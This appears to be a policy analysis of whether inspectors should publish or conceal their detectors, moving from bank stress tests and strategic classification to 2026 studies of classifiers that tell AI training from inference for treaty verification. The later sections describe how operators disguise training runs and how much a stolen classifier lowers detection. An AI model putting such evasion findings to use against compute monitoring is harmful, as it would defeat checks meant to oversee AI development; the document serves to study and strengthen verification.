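Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, put both problems into one model. A bank chooses between a safe investment and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky investment would perform in a crisis and wants to make it regardless, but the regulator wants it made only if it would perform well enough. The regulator has a noisy estimate of that performance from its own model and fails the bank if the estimate is below a pass mark. A bank that fails has to give up the investment and bears a further cost, such as a fall in its share price. The safe investment always passes. Leitner and Williams ask whether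 the regulator should show the bank its estimate before the bank invests.

Suppose a bank can make three kinds of risky loan, 100 of each, and the regulator's model scores every loan from 1 to 4.

| Loans with a score of | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound loans | 5 | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Weak loans | 20 | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| Bad loans | 70 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

A loan passes if it scores 3 or 4. The bank gains 1 from each loan that passes and loses 5 from each one that fails. Society gains 1 from a sound loan that passes, loses 1 from a weak one and loses 2 from a bad one.

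If the regulator publishes its model, the bank can work out every loan's score in advance. It makes all the loans that will pass (80 sound, 30 weak and 10 bad), and society gains 80 − 30 − 20 = 30. The bank games the test by making 40 loans that it knows are poor but that the model rates well.

If the regulator keeps the model secret, the bank has to weigh the risk of failure. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 5, the bank is deterred when the chance of failure exceeds 1/6, about 17%. Weak and bad loans fail far more often than that, so the bank avoids them. But sound loans fail 20% of the time, so it avoids those too, and society gains nothing.

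An easier test solves this. If a score of 2 also passes, a sound loan fails only 5% of the time and the bank makes it. A weak loan still fails 20% of the time, so the bank avoids it. Society gains 95. Leitner and Williams prove that in their model secrecy is always better than publication if the regulator can set the pass mark freely. The easier test has to stay secret, though, because if the bank could see the scores, it would add 80 weak loans and 30 bad ones to the 95 sound ones, and society would lose 45.

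The proof also assumes that the regulator can fit the pass mark to the bank. Leitner and Williams's 2020 working paper shows that publication can be better than secrecy when one pass mark has to serve very different banks. Suppose a second bank loses only a third of a unit by failing, so it makes any loan with a failure risk below 75%. With the original pass mark, it makes weak loans as well as sound ones, and society gains 50 from its lending. With the easier mark, it makes bad loans too, and society loses 45. Under secrecy, the two banks together produce a gain of at most 50, whichever pass mark the regulator picks, while publication with the original mark produces 60.

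### Revealing part of the score

The regulator can also reveal partial information. Under a cutoff rule, it tells the bank only whether a loan's score is above or below a certain point.

This can reduce over-caution if the regulator cannot change the pass mark. Suppose it warns the first bank about loans that score 1 and says nothing about the rest. Of the 95 sound loans without a warning, 15 fail, or just under 16%. That is below the bank's threshold, so the bank makes these loans, and society gains 80 instead of nothing. Most weak and bad loans without a warning still fail, so the bank keeps avoiding them.

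A cutoff can also restrain a bank that has little fear of failing, even if the regulator can choose the pass mark. The regulator accepts some gaming of the top scores to make the bank more careful about the others. Suppose the regulator keeps the original pass mark and tells the second bank when a loan scores 4. The bank makes all of those loans, good or bad, for a gain of 50 − 15 − 10 = 25. When the regulator says nothing, the bank knows that the score is at most 3. A weak loan then fails 82% of the time, so the bank makes only sound ones, and 30 of them pass. This brings society's total gain to 55, compared with at most 50 under full secrecy.

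A less obvious rule does better still. The regulator tells the second bank either "1 or 4" or "2 or 3". A bank with a sound loan that hears "1 or 4" can be fairly sure the score is 4. If the loan is bad, the score is almost certainly 1, so the bank drops it. The bank therefore makes only sound and weak loans, for a gain of 50 − 15 = 35. A bank that hears "2 or 3" makes only sound loans, which add 30, because weak loans fail 77% of the time and bad ones 80%. Society gains 65 in total.

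Leitner and Williams call such rules single-peaked. The bank's caution peaks when the score is around the pass mark and is weakest when the score is very low or very high. They show that the best rule has this shape whenever full secrecy would leave the bank too reckless. If the regulator can only divide the scores into unbroken ranges, a simple cutoff is best.

The regulator has to be bound by its rule, as with the parking signals described earlier. No regulator discloses scores in this way. The closest practice was the Federal Reserve's policy, from 2019, of publishing some of its equations and showing how its models treated hypothetical loan portfolios. Leitner and Williams warn that banks might crowd into those portfolios because they know how the portfolios would score, which would leave many banks exposed to the same shock.

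### A published test that failed

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the US government's stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy or guarantee home loans, was public in every detail. The law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to disclose its model, and OFHEO published even the individual coefficients. Frame, Gerardi and Willen report in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that in all 24 quarters the test was in force, both companies held far more capital than it required. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control. The rescue eventually cost the Treasury $187.5 billion.

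OFHEO fitted its model to mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending standards were changing. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted four to five times as often as the model predicted. Frame and colleagues re-estimated the model every quarter on newer loans, and its default forecasts began to climb in 2005. When they also added information such as credit scores, the test showed a capital shortfall a year earlier than OFHEO's version could have. OFHEO's scenario was also too mild, because it assumed house prices would fall by 11% and they fell by 18%. With the actual fall in prices, the improved model would have shown the shortfall at the end of 2006, almost two years before the takeover.

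These reconstructions measure the harm done by leaving the model unchanged, not the effect of publishing it. If OFHEO had updated the model and published every update, the test would have given the same warnings. But disclosure may have contributed indirectly to the harm. Frame and colleagues suggest that the duty to publish may be one reason OFHEO left the model alone, since any material change would have required a cumbersome official procedure. A regulator could avoid much of that by publishing a rule for re-estimating the model on each quarter's data, so that routine updates needed no new procedure.

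Disclosure could also have done direct harm by helping Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac game the model. They knew it ignored how well borrowers had documented their income, and could have bought poorly documented loans for that reason. The reconstructions do not test whether they did. The case also does not support the hope that outsiders will find the flaws in a published model. When the test came into force in 2002, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that a company able to meet its standard had almost no risk of insolvency.

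### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

For years the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, described its stress-test models only in broad terms. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, defended this in a September 2016 speech that Leitner and Williams quote. He argued that if the Fed fully disclosed its models, banks would choose their investments to suit them and take risks in areas that the models captured badly.

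Since 2020 the Fed has used stress test results to set each large bank's stress capital buffer, the capital it must hold above the minimum. An unexpected result can therefore change a bank's requirement from one year to the next. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would make the test more open, and that month trade groups representing banks such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs sued it for more transparency and a say in the rules. *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, as saying she was disappointed that the Fed had acted only when a lawsuit had become inevitable.

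In October 2025 the Fed released full documentation of its stress test models. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed doing so every year and inviting public comment on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. It argued that banks could plan better if they knew how much capital each line of business would need, and that they might then lend more. The groups that had sued made a similar case in a joint statement quoted by the trade publication ABA Banking Journal (2025), blaming the secrecy for making credit scarcer and more expensive. This matches the over-caution in Leitner and Williams's model, though the banks also had an interest in lower capital requirements.

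In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Fed governor Michael Barr argued against publishing the Fed's models (Barr, 2025). He expected banks to move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and to buy temporary hedges that reduce losses in the test but would be unrealistic to maintain in a real crisis. He thought yearly public review would make the models slow to change, as may have happened at OFHEO. He also expected banks to object to whatever raised their requirements and keep quiet about errors in their favour, so that the comments would push requirements down. Banks might also neglect their own risk models and all rely on the Fed's. He added that the Fed could not reverse publication if it proved to be a mistake.

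Barr also calculated that new versions of three models would have raised the banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. That increase comes from changing the models and would be the same if the Fed had kept the new models secret. The Fed expected a separate change to its model of bank revenue to offset most of the increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

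Barr preferred to stop using the test to set capital requirements, according to the law firm Orrick (2025). The Fed could then vary the test freely and use it to look for weaknesses. Banks would have much less reason to game it, and an unexpected result would do them much less harm. Banking Dive reported that the Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that had sued, called Barr's approach poor policy and inconsistent with the law.

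On 30 September 2026 the Fed voted six to one to adopt the reforms. It will average each bank's results over two years, Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. This will start in 2028, according to 鲍 (2026), in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Barr, who dissented, said the changes would significantly weaken the test and the banks' resilience.

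It is too early to say who is right, because the banks have had the full models only since October 2025 and have had little reason to game them. In February 2026 the Fed froze their capital buffers until 2027 (Bloomberg Government, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, 2026), so a better result in the 2026 test did not lower a bank's requirement. Barr also dissented from the freeze, which he treats in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026) as the stagnation he had predicted. But one delay during a change of system is weak evidence of a lasting problem.

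In June's test, the banks' capital fell by less than in any year since 2020, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). Gaming is only one possible explanation, since Barr had already described the proposed scenario as mild compared with earlier ones, and the Fed had planned to change several models for the same test. Any effect on lending will also take time to appear, and we won't know whether the banks have become weaker until there is a real recession.

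Gaming might be visible sooner, because the largest banks also have to run stress tests with their own models. If they start to expand fastest in assets where the Fed's model projects smaller losses than their own models do, they are probably gaming the test.

### Giving up permitted activity

The over-caution in Leitner and Williams's model can affect any inspectee whose permitted activities might look like violations. Suppose an activity is worth b to a compliant inspectee, the detector wrongly flags it with probability f, and a false alarm costs the inspectee K, even if it later clears its name. The inspectee goes ahead only if

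f < b/(b + K).

This has the same form as the deterrence threshold. If the penalty for violations also falls on those who are wrongly flagged, raising it leads compliant inspectees to give up more permitted activity.

Suppose an inspectee would lose 19 times as much from a false alarm as it would gain from a permitted activity without one. It goes ahead if the chance of a false alarm is below 5%. The true rate is 2%, so it goes ahead if the inspector publishes that figure. If the inspector keeps the rate secret and the inspectee thinks 2% and 12% are equally likely, the average is 7% and it gives up the activity. If the loss were only nine times the gain, the limit would be 10%. An inspectee that averages the two rates would go ahead, but one that assumes the worst would not. So the ambiguity aversion that might help a secretive inspector deter violators also makes secrecy more harmful to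 those who comply.

There is some evidence that regulatory uncertainty has this effect. Leitner and Williams cite a 2016 study by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino, which suggests that banks made fewer mortgage loans while they were unsure how regulators would treat a certain class of mortgage. But those banks were waiting for a rule, and a hidden detector might affect them differently.

An inspector can easily overlook this loss, because a project that nobody starts leaves no record and a fall in alarms looks like better compliance. Inspectees can complain, but like the banks, they have a reason to exaggerate.

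The inspector can reduce the burden on compliant inspectees without revealing how the detector works. It can publish the false-alarm rate, or lower K by responding to a first alarm with a quick check instead of a penalty. It can also publish a list of activities it will always treat as permitted. Compliant inspectees may then keep to the list even when something else would be more useful, much as banks might crowd into the Fed's sample portfolios. Violators will try to make their work look like something on the list.

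### The price of opacity

Secrecy harms compliant people in a different way when they have to do something to show that they comply. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that uses a classifier to decide who gets a loan. Applicants can change their details with some effort or expense, for example by opening more credit cards. The lender expects this, so it sets a higher bar.

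Suppose an applicant is creditworthy if their true score is at least 50, and anyone can raise the score the lender sees by up to 10 points. The lender publishes a cutoff of 60. Everyone with a true score between 50 and 60 raises their visible score to 60 and gets a loan. Nobody with a true score below 50 can reach the cutoff, so the lender makes no mistakes.

Now suppose the lender keeps the bar secret, and applicants guess from other people's results that it is 58. Those between 50 and 58 raise their scores to 58, and those between 58 and 60 think they have already done enough. The lender refuses them all, so every creditworthy applicant between 50 and 60 misses out on a loan because of a two-point mistake. Guessing too high does less damage. If applicants think the bar is 62, only those between 50 and 52 lose out, because they believe they cannot reach it and do not try.

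Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the classifier's error rate when people have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. In the example, it is the share of applicants who are creditworthy but lose their loan because of the wrong guess. The price can be negative, since a wrong guess may also stop someone from gaming the classifier. But it must be positive if the share of people whose result changes under secrecy is more than twice the published classifier's error rate. Secrecy can't correct more errors than the published classifier makes, so more than half of the changes must be new errors.

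Ghalme and colleagues also simulated lending with 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American lending website. Each simulated applicant learned the rule from a sample of other people's results. The price of opacity was about nine percentage points with small samples and still about four when each applicant had seen 4,096 results. With the smallest samples, the lender refused roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved under a published rule.

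These results are compatible with Leitner and Williams's proof that secrecy is better, because secrecy has different effects in the two models. In the stress-test model, a sound loan needs no adjustment to pass, and fear of failing keeps banks away from poor loans. In the lending model, the lender raises its threshold because of gaming, so creditworthy applicants have to adjust their details to meet it, and they can't do that reliably without knowing where it is. The lender also designs its rule for applicants who know it, then hides it from them. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender able to predict how applicants will guess could take those guesses into account, but they consider that less realistic.

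Secrecy also favours those who can learn from others. In the simulations, applicants with few connections on the website had fewer results to learn from and were more likely to lose a loan they deserved. A company with many data centres would also see more of an inspector's verdicts than a company with one, and could more easily learn to avoid false alarms.

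## What follows for a detector that tells AI training from inference?

The detectors in the running example, which catch 90% and 10% of violations, are invented, but researchers in two 2026 studies built real workload classifiers and then tried to fool them. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, reported in June, uses the readings chips give about themselves, while Gargiulo and Kulp's, reported in September, uses a probe around the power cables of a single chip. Neither study is about secrecy, but Rahman and Tajdari tested evaders who knew different amounts about the detector, so their results give a rough idea of how much an inspector gains by keeping the detector secret.

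### Two measured detectors

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of which the researchers had disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 were other work, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier processed the readings in 30-second segments and labelled 98.2% of them correctly. It identified 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training. On undisguised work it was almost never wrong, even with a chip model it had not been trained on.

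A chip doing permitted work all day produces 2,880 stretches of 30 seconds. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, that means about 88 false alarms a day, more than any inspector could act on. The errors probably cluster in particular kinds of work, so some operators would see few false alarms and others many. Rahman and Tajdari also checked a simpler measure, the amount of arithmetic a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory. By that measure, 101 of 286 permitted configurations looked like training, which is why their classifier also relies on how the readings change over time.

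Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings on one NVIDIA H200, sampling the current ten million times a second. The recordings covered 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. They then made another 680 recordings of training under four disguises. One disguise was much harder to catch than the rest, so they added a second test for the optimizer update. They tuned this test so that no recording of permitted work in their collection triggered it. When they tuned it on some recordings and tried it on others, it raised the false alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points for a detector trained without disguised recordings and by 2.5 points for one trained with them.

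Both studies used far fewer chips than a data centre does. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single physical chip, and their inference runs processed prompts without generating answers. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, and their evaders worked only with standard software.

Their method also needs readings that the operator cannot fake. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that current commercial chips have no trustworthy way to monitor their own use. Rahman and Tajdari list what a treaty would have to add: a protected way to read the counters, a signed channel to the inspector, and a guarantee that the monitoring software is genuine. Without these, an operator could send readings from an innocent job, and keeping the classifier secret would make no difference.

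### Results by what the evader knew

Rahman and Tajdari played both evader and detector over five rounds. In each round they designed new disguises aimed at the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained the classifier on them. To measure how well it handled an unfamiliar disguise, they trained it on all the others and tested it on the one they had left out. In the fifth round, the evader could examine the classifier's internals.

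| What each side knew | Disguised training caught |
|---|---|
| Detector had never seen a disguise; one chip | 0–100% |
| Detector had learned from other disguises; evader had not seen its internals; one chip | 59–100%, average 94% |
| The same, with training spread over several chips | 99.6–100% |
| Evader had seen the internals of the detector in use | 6–100% |
| Evader had seen an older version; detector had since learned from other attacks of that kind | 43–87% |
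| Detector had learned from the same disguise | 100% |

Detection improved over the rounds that make up the one-chip average of 94%. In the first round, the retrained classifier caught one unfamiliar disguise only 59% of the time. By the fourth, it caught unfamiliar disguises 98% to 100% of the time. Learning from more disguises seems to have helped it with new ones, although the later disguises may have been easier to catch.

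The power probe gave similar results. Gargiulo and Kulp trained their classifier on three of the four disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises, and between 48% and 88% for the hardest one, depending on the language model. The second test raised the rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%. But the researchers designed that test after seeing the disguise it had to catch, so the 98% is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch a new one. They did not test the detector against an evader who had a copy of it.

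### What secrecy is worth

If the inspector monitors every chip continuously, as in the running example, a catch rate of d deters any violation whose gain is at most d/(1 − d) times the loss (the deterrence threshold, rearranged). A 94% catch rate deters gains of up to about 15 times the loss, an 87% rate up to about 7 times, and a 43% rate up to three quarters of the loss. A 6% rate deters almost nothing.

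An evader who has a copy of the detector in use can lower the detection rate by as much as 88 percentage points. Retraining the detector recovers most of that loss, but the rate remains 7 to 51 points lower against attacks of the same kind that the new version has not seen. With g = L, the threshold is 0.5, so a 7-point shortfall does not matter because detection is still 87%, but a 51-point shortfall does because it reduces detection to 43%.

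A thief also knows its chance of being detected, unlike the inspectee in the running example. It can test disguises against the stolen copy in private until one works, so it will use the attack that succeeds 94% of the time rather than a typical one. It then violates with confidence, while the inspector still believes that it catches 94% of violations.

Retraining the detector reduces that confidence. The thief has two kinds of attack left, and the new version catches one 87% of the time and the other 43%. If the thief can't tell which is which, it faces an average detection probability of 65% and complies, but if it finds out, by stealing the new version or by probing, it uses the attack with the 43% detection rate and violates. For this inspectee, the doubt that retraining creates matters as much as the improvement in the detector.

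These figures are rough. The 43% comes from only three variants of one attack, and the evaders in the first four rounds were hardly ignorant, since they had also built the classifier. A real operator without inside knowledge might do worse, and a state with a large laboratory might do better.

The largest uncertainty is whether a 43% catch rate applies to whole runs, because the classifier judges short stretches of readings. If a disguised run triggers it in 43% of stretches and permitted work triggers it in 3%, an hour of monitoring would produce about 52 alarms for the disguised run and 4 for the permitted work. The inspector could easily tell them apart, and secrecy would be worth much less than the calculation suggests. But if the classifier always catches some runs and never catches others, monitoring for longer adds nothing.

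### What secrecy cannot add

Some of the inspector's advantage does not depend on what the evader knows. Training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it, because training adds a backward pass. An operator can spread that energy use over time or train less, but cannot avoid it. Energy use does not reveal training by itself, because the inspector would also have to know how much permitted work the chip had done, but hiding it limits how fast or how much the operator can train.

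Gargiulo and Kulp tested disguises on four language models and found that they slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a disguised run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. If the gain from cheating shrinks in proportion, the deterrence threshold falls from 0.5 to between 0.42 and 0.23. Their hardest disguise, which is similar to one that Rahman and Tajdari caught 43% of the time, slowed training by at least 34%. That lowers the threshold to 0.40 or less, so a 43% catch rate would be just enough to deter.

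However, the gain may not shrink in proportion to the slowdown. A run that takes three times as long may be worthless if the advantage goes to whoever trains a model first, but if nobody else is training, the delay may add little more than the cost of electricity. An operator with spare chips could also use more of them to reduce the delay. A slowdown of this size would not make a detector with a catch rate of 6% an adequate deterrent.

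A violator would need many chips that exchange data anyway. Even at its theoretical top speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, a single NVIDIA H100 would take two months to reach the level at which the draft treaty starts to supervise training and 16 years to reach the level it bans. Rahman and Tajdari caught nearly everything when chips exchanged data, but their four multi-chip disguises date from the round before evaders saw the classifier's internals. A treaty body would most need to find out how well a violator could hide training across thousands of chips, which is still unknown.

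The closest evidence comes from simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), which model a meter on a data centre's power supply. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, and the detector looks for that rhythm in the power draw. The simulated operator knows the detector, its settings, its alarm threshold and the meter's specification, as it would if all of these were published.

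Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding training from the detector. Only one worked, and it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, this method also required 93% to 267% more computing to train a model equally well.

If the 87% figure is right, secrecy could add at most 13 percentage points to this detector, whereas it seemed to add up to 88 to the classifier. One likely reason is that the classifier learned its rules from examples and picked up quirks that an evader could exploit, while the power detector relies on a single feature of how large training runs work. But the power detector faced an easier test, because the operators in its simulations chose from a fixed list of strategies, whereas the evaders in the classifier study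 searched for flaws. The simulations also left out some ways of hiding that a rich state might try, and other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm can set off the detector.

### What the verification reports assumed

Two earlier reports on verifying AI agreements were less optimistic about classifiers. The first, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation where Rahman also works. Scher and Thiergart assumed that a state could easily fool a detector based on measures such as power draw, for example by making training 20% slower so that it looked like inference. They thought such a state could tolerate the slowdown.

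The 2026 results suggest that this assumption was too pessimistic about evaders who have not seen the detector. The disguises added more than 20% overhead, and retrained classifiers still caught most of them. The assumption is more plausible for an evader who has a copy of the detector. It was also about governments with large budgets, and nobody has tested the classifiers against such a government.

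Scher and Thiergart suggested two alternatives that depend less on secrecy. In the first, inspectors get temporary access to an operator's code, confirm that the chips are doing permitted work, and record the signals. Later they check only that the signals still match. An evader then has to imitate the signals of one particular job, which is harder than making training not look like training.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this idea on one H200 with a very small language model. The detector learned only from permitted work, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches of training under five disguises. Run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false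 alarms a day.

Kimpson did not test an operator that adapts its disguise to the detector. The method also has a weakness that secrecy cannot fix. The operator takes part in the original recordings, and if it contaminates them with training, the detector can miss hidden training without raising false alarms on permitted work. Supervising the recordings closely would help more than hiding the analysis.

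The other alternative is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of about 128 and restricting the data that flows between groups. They estimate that, for the large model Llama 3.1 405B, each group would have to exchange 131 gigabytes a second in ordinary training but would need only 85 kilobytes a second to receive prompts. Newer training methods might cut the training requirement to 13 megabytes a second. Even then, a limit of 125 kilobytes a second would slow training about a hundredfold and still let the model answer questions.

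Inspectors could check the cables and switches with visits and cameras, and the limit can be public because knowing it does not help anyone evade it. But the limit could block permitted work with images and video, and further progress in training methods could make it useless.

The second report, a RAND working paper, is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). It includes workload classification only among its supplementary methods because the technique is too coarse. A classifier can detect that a chip is training, but not whether the training is forbidden. The same problem applies to the draft treaty, which allows small training runs. A correct alarm may concern a legal run, so the inspector needs other evidence, such as how many chips took part and for how long, before calling the run a violation.

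Baker and colleagues also suggest that the best balance between openness and secrecy may be to have some details vetted publicly and keep others confidential. Daley similarly proposes that a panel trusted by both sides test the detectors, keep the methods secret, and release its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. Neither source tests these design judgments.

### Three disclosure policies compared

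An inspector with a learned classifier could keep everything secret, publish everything, or publish the catch rate while hiding the features and retraining often.

| | Full secrecy | Full publication | Published catch rate, hidden features, frequent retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probing** | One unpunished probe can end deterrence | Operators can test disguises at home | One escape says little about a proven rate |
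| **Theft** | Catch rate can fall to 6% without the inspector knowing | Every evader already has a copy | A stolen copy goes out of date |
| **Suspicion of bluffing** | High | Low | Low, if each version passes a trial |
| **False alarms** | Operators cannot predict them | Operators can check their work in advance | Operators know the rate, but a new version may flag different work |

Full secrecy is the most fragile of these, because it can stop deterring an operator who probes once without being punished or who suspects the inspector is bluffing. Operators can also use the 2026 studies to estimate what such a detector catches, so a silent inspector would hide only how far its own detector differs from the published ones.

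Full publication helps operators who comply, because they can run the detector on their own work before an inspector does and change anything that sets it off. Other states can check the method too, which makes an accusation easier to believe. But publishing a learned classifier gives every evader the same access as the thief. Retraining would not fix this, because the inspector would publish the new version too, and evaders could search it for flaws. On the evidence so far, full publication is safe only for detectors like the simulated power meter or for physical limits on data flow.

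Partial disclosure copes best with theft, provided that retraining is faster than a forbidden run. Suppose a run lasts three months, the inspector introduces a new version each month, and the violator has stolen the first one. Take 6% as the chance that the stolen version catches the run and 43% as the chance for each later version, the worst figure in the study. If the later versions miss independently, the chance of getting caught is

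1 − 0.94 × 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.69,

which is above the threshold when g = L. If the two later versions share a blind spot, so that the second misses whatever the first missed, the chance is only 1 − 0.94 × 0.57, or about 0.46.

So the new versions have to differ from the old ones, and retraining on a schedule does not ensure that. Rahman and Tajdari improved their classifier by training it on new attacks and more examples of permitted work, and by adding new features. An inspector would need a permanent team to keep devising new attacks, and would have to guard the team's work as carefully as the detector. The inspector should also retrain the detector on a fixed timetable, whether or not it suspects a theft, because a competent thief would leave no sign.

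An inspector can hide which features the classifier uses without hiding the equipment. Operators will want proof that a device in their data centre is not spying on them, and Baker and colleagues propose simple sensors with open designs, which operators could scan or take apart at random. The analysis could run on computers that the inspector controls, in a building where the operator controls what leaves. By letting out only a yes or a no, the operator can protect its secrets without seeing the classifier.

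The published catch rate also needs proof. A blind demonstration can provide it for one version of the detector, but the result no longer applies once the inspector retrains the detector. Small trials are also imprecise. If a detector catches 19 of 20 disguised runs, its true catch rate could be as low as 75% at the usual 95% confidence level. Publishing a minimum catch rate that every version must meet before the inspector uses it would be more practical.

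The inspector has to decide which evader that minimum refers to. It could promise 90% detection against unfamiliar disguises with some confidence, but the 2026 results support only about 43% against someone who holds the previous version of the detector. If the inspector announced the lower figure, an inspectee with g = L would learn that stealing the detector makes cheating worthwhile, unless the slowdown has already removed enough of the gain. Announcing only the higher figure would mislead readers who took it to cover theft. The inspector should probably publish the higher figure, say plainly what it covers, and work on raising the lower one.

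Frequently retraining the detector creates a problem for compliant operators, because work that passed in March may set off an alarm in April. The inspector can limit this by testing each version on a fixed library of permitted work and rejecting any version that flags more of it than the last. It can also respond to alarms gradually. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first and moving to a focused investigation or more intrusive checks only if doubts remain. With thousands of alarms a day, the inspector could not ask about each one, so it would first have to wait for a pattern across many chips or hours.

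Rahman and Tajdari released their classifier and the code for their disguises, and they invite others to attack the classifier and publish what works. Gargiulo and Kulp released all 1,610 of their recordings, partly so that others can develop stronger evasions. Such openness makes sense while no treaty depends on these detectors, because a weakness found now does no harm and the classifier caught every kind of disguise it was trained on. A treaty body could start from the public work and then train its own version on attacks it keeps secret.

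How much an inspector would gain from keeping the classifier's details secret depends on an experiment that nobody has finished. Rahman and Tajdari stopped after one round in which the evader could see inside the classifier. They do not know whether further rounds would make the classifier resistant to such attacks in general, or whether an evader with a copy could always avoid detection. They also do not know how much the evader would have to slow its training to do so.
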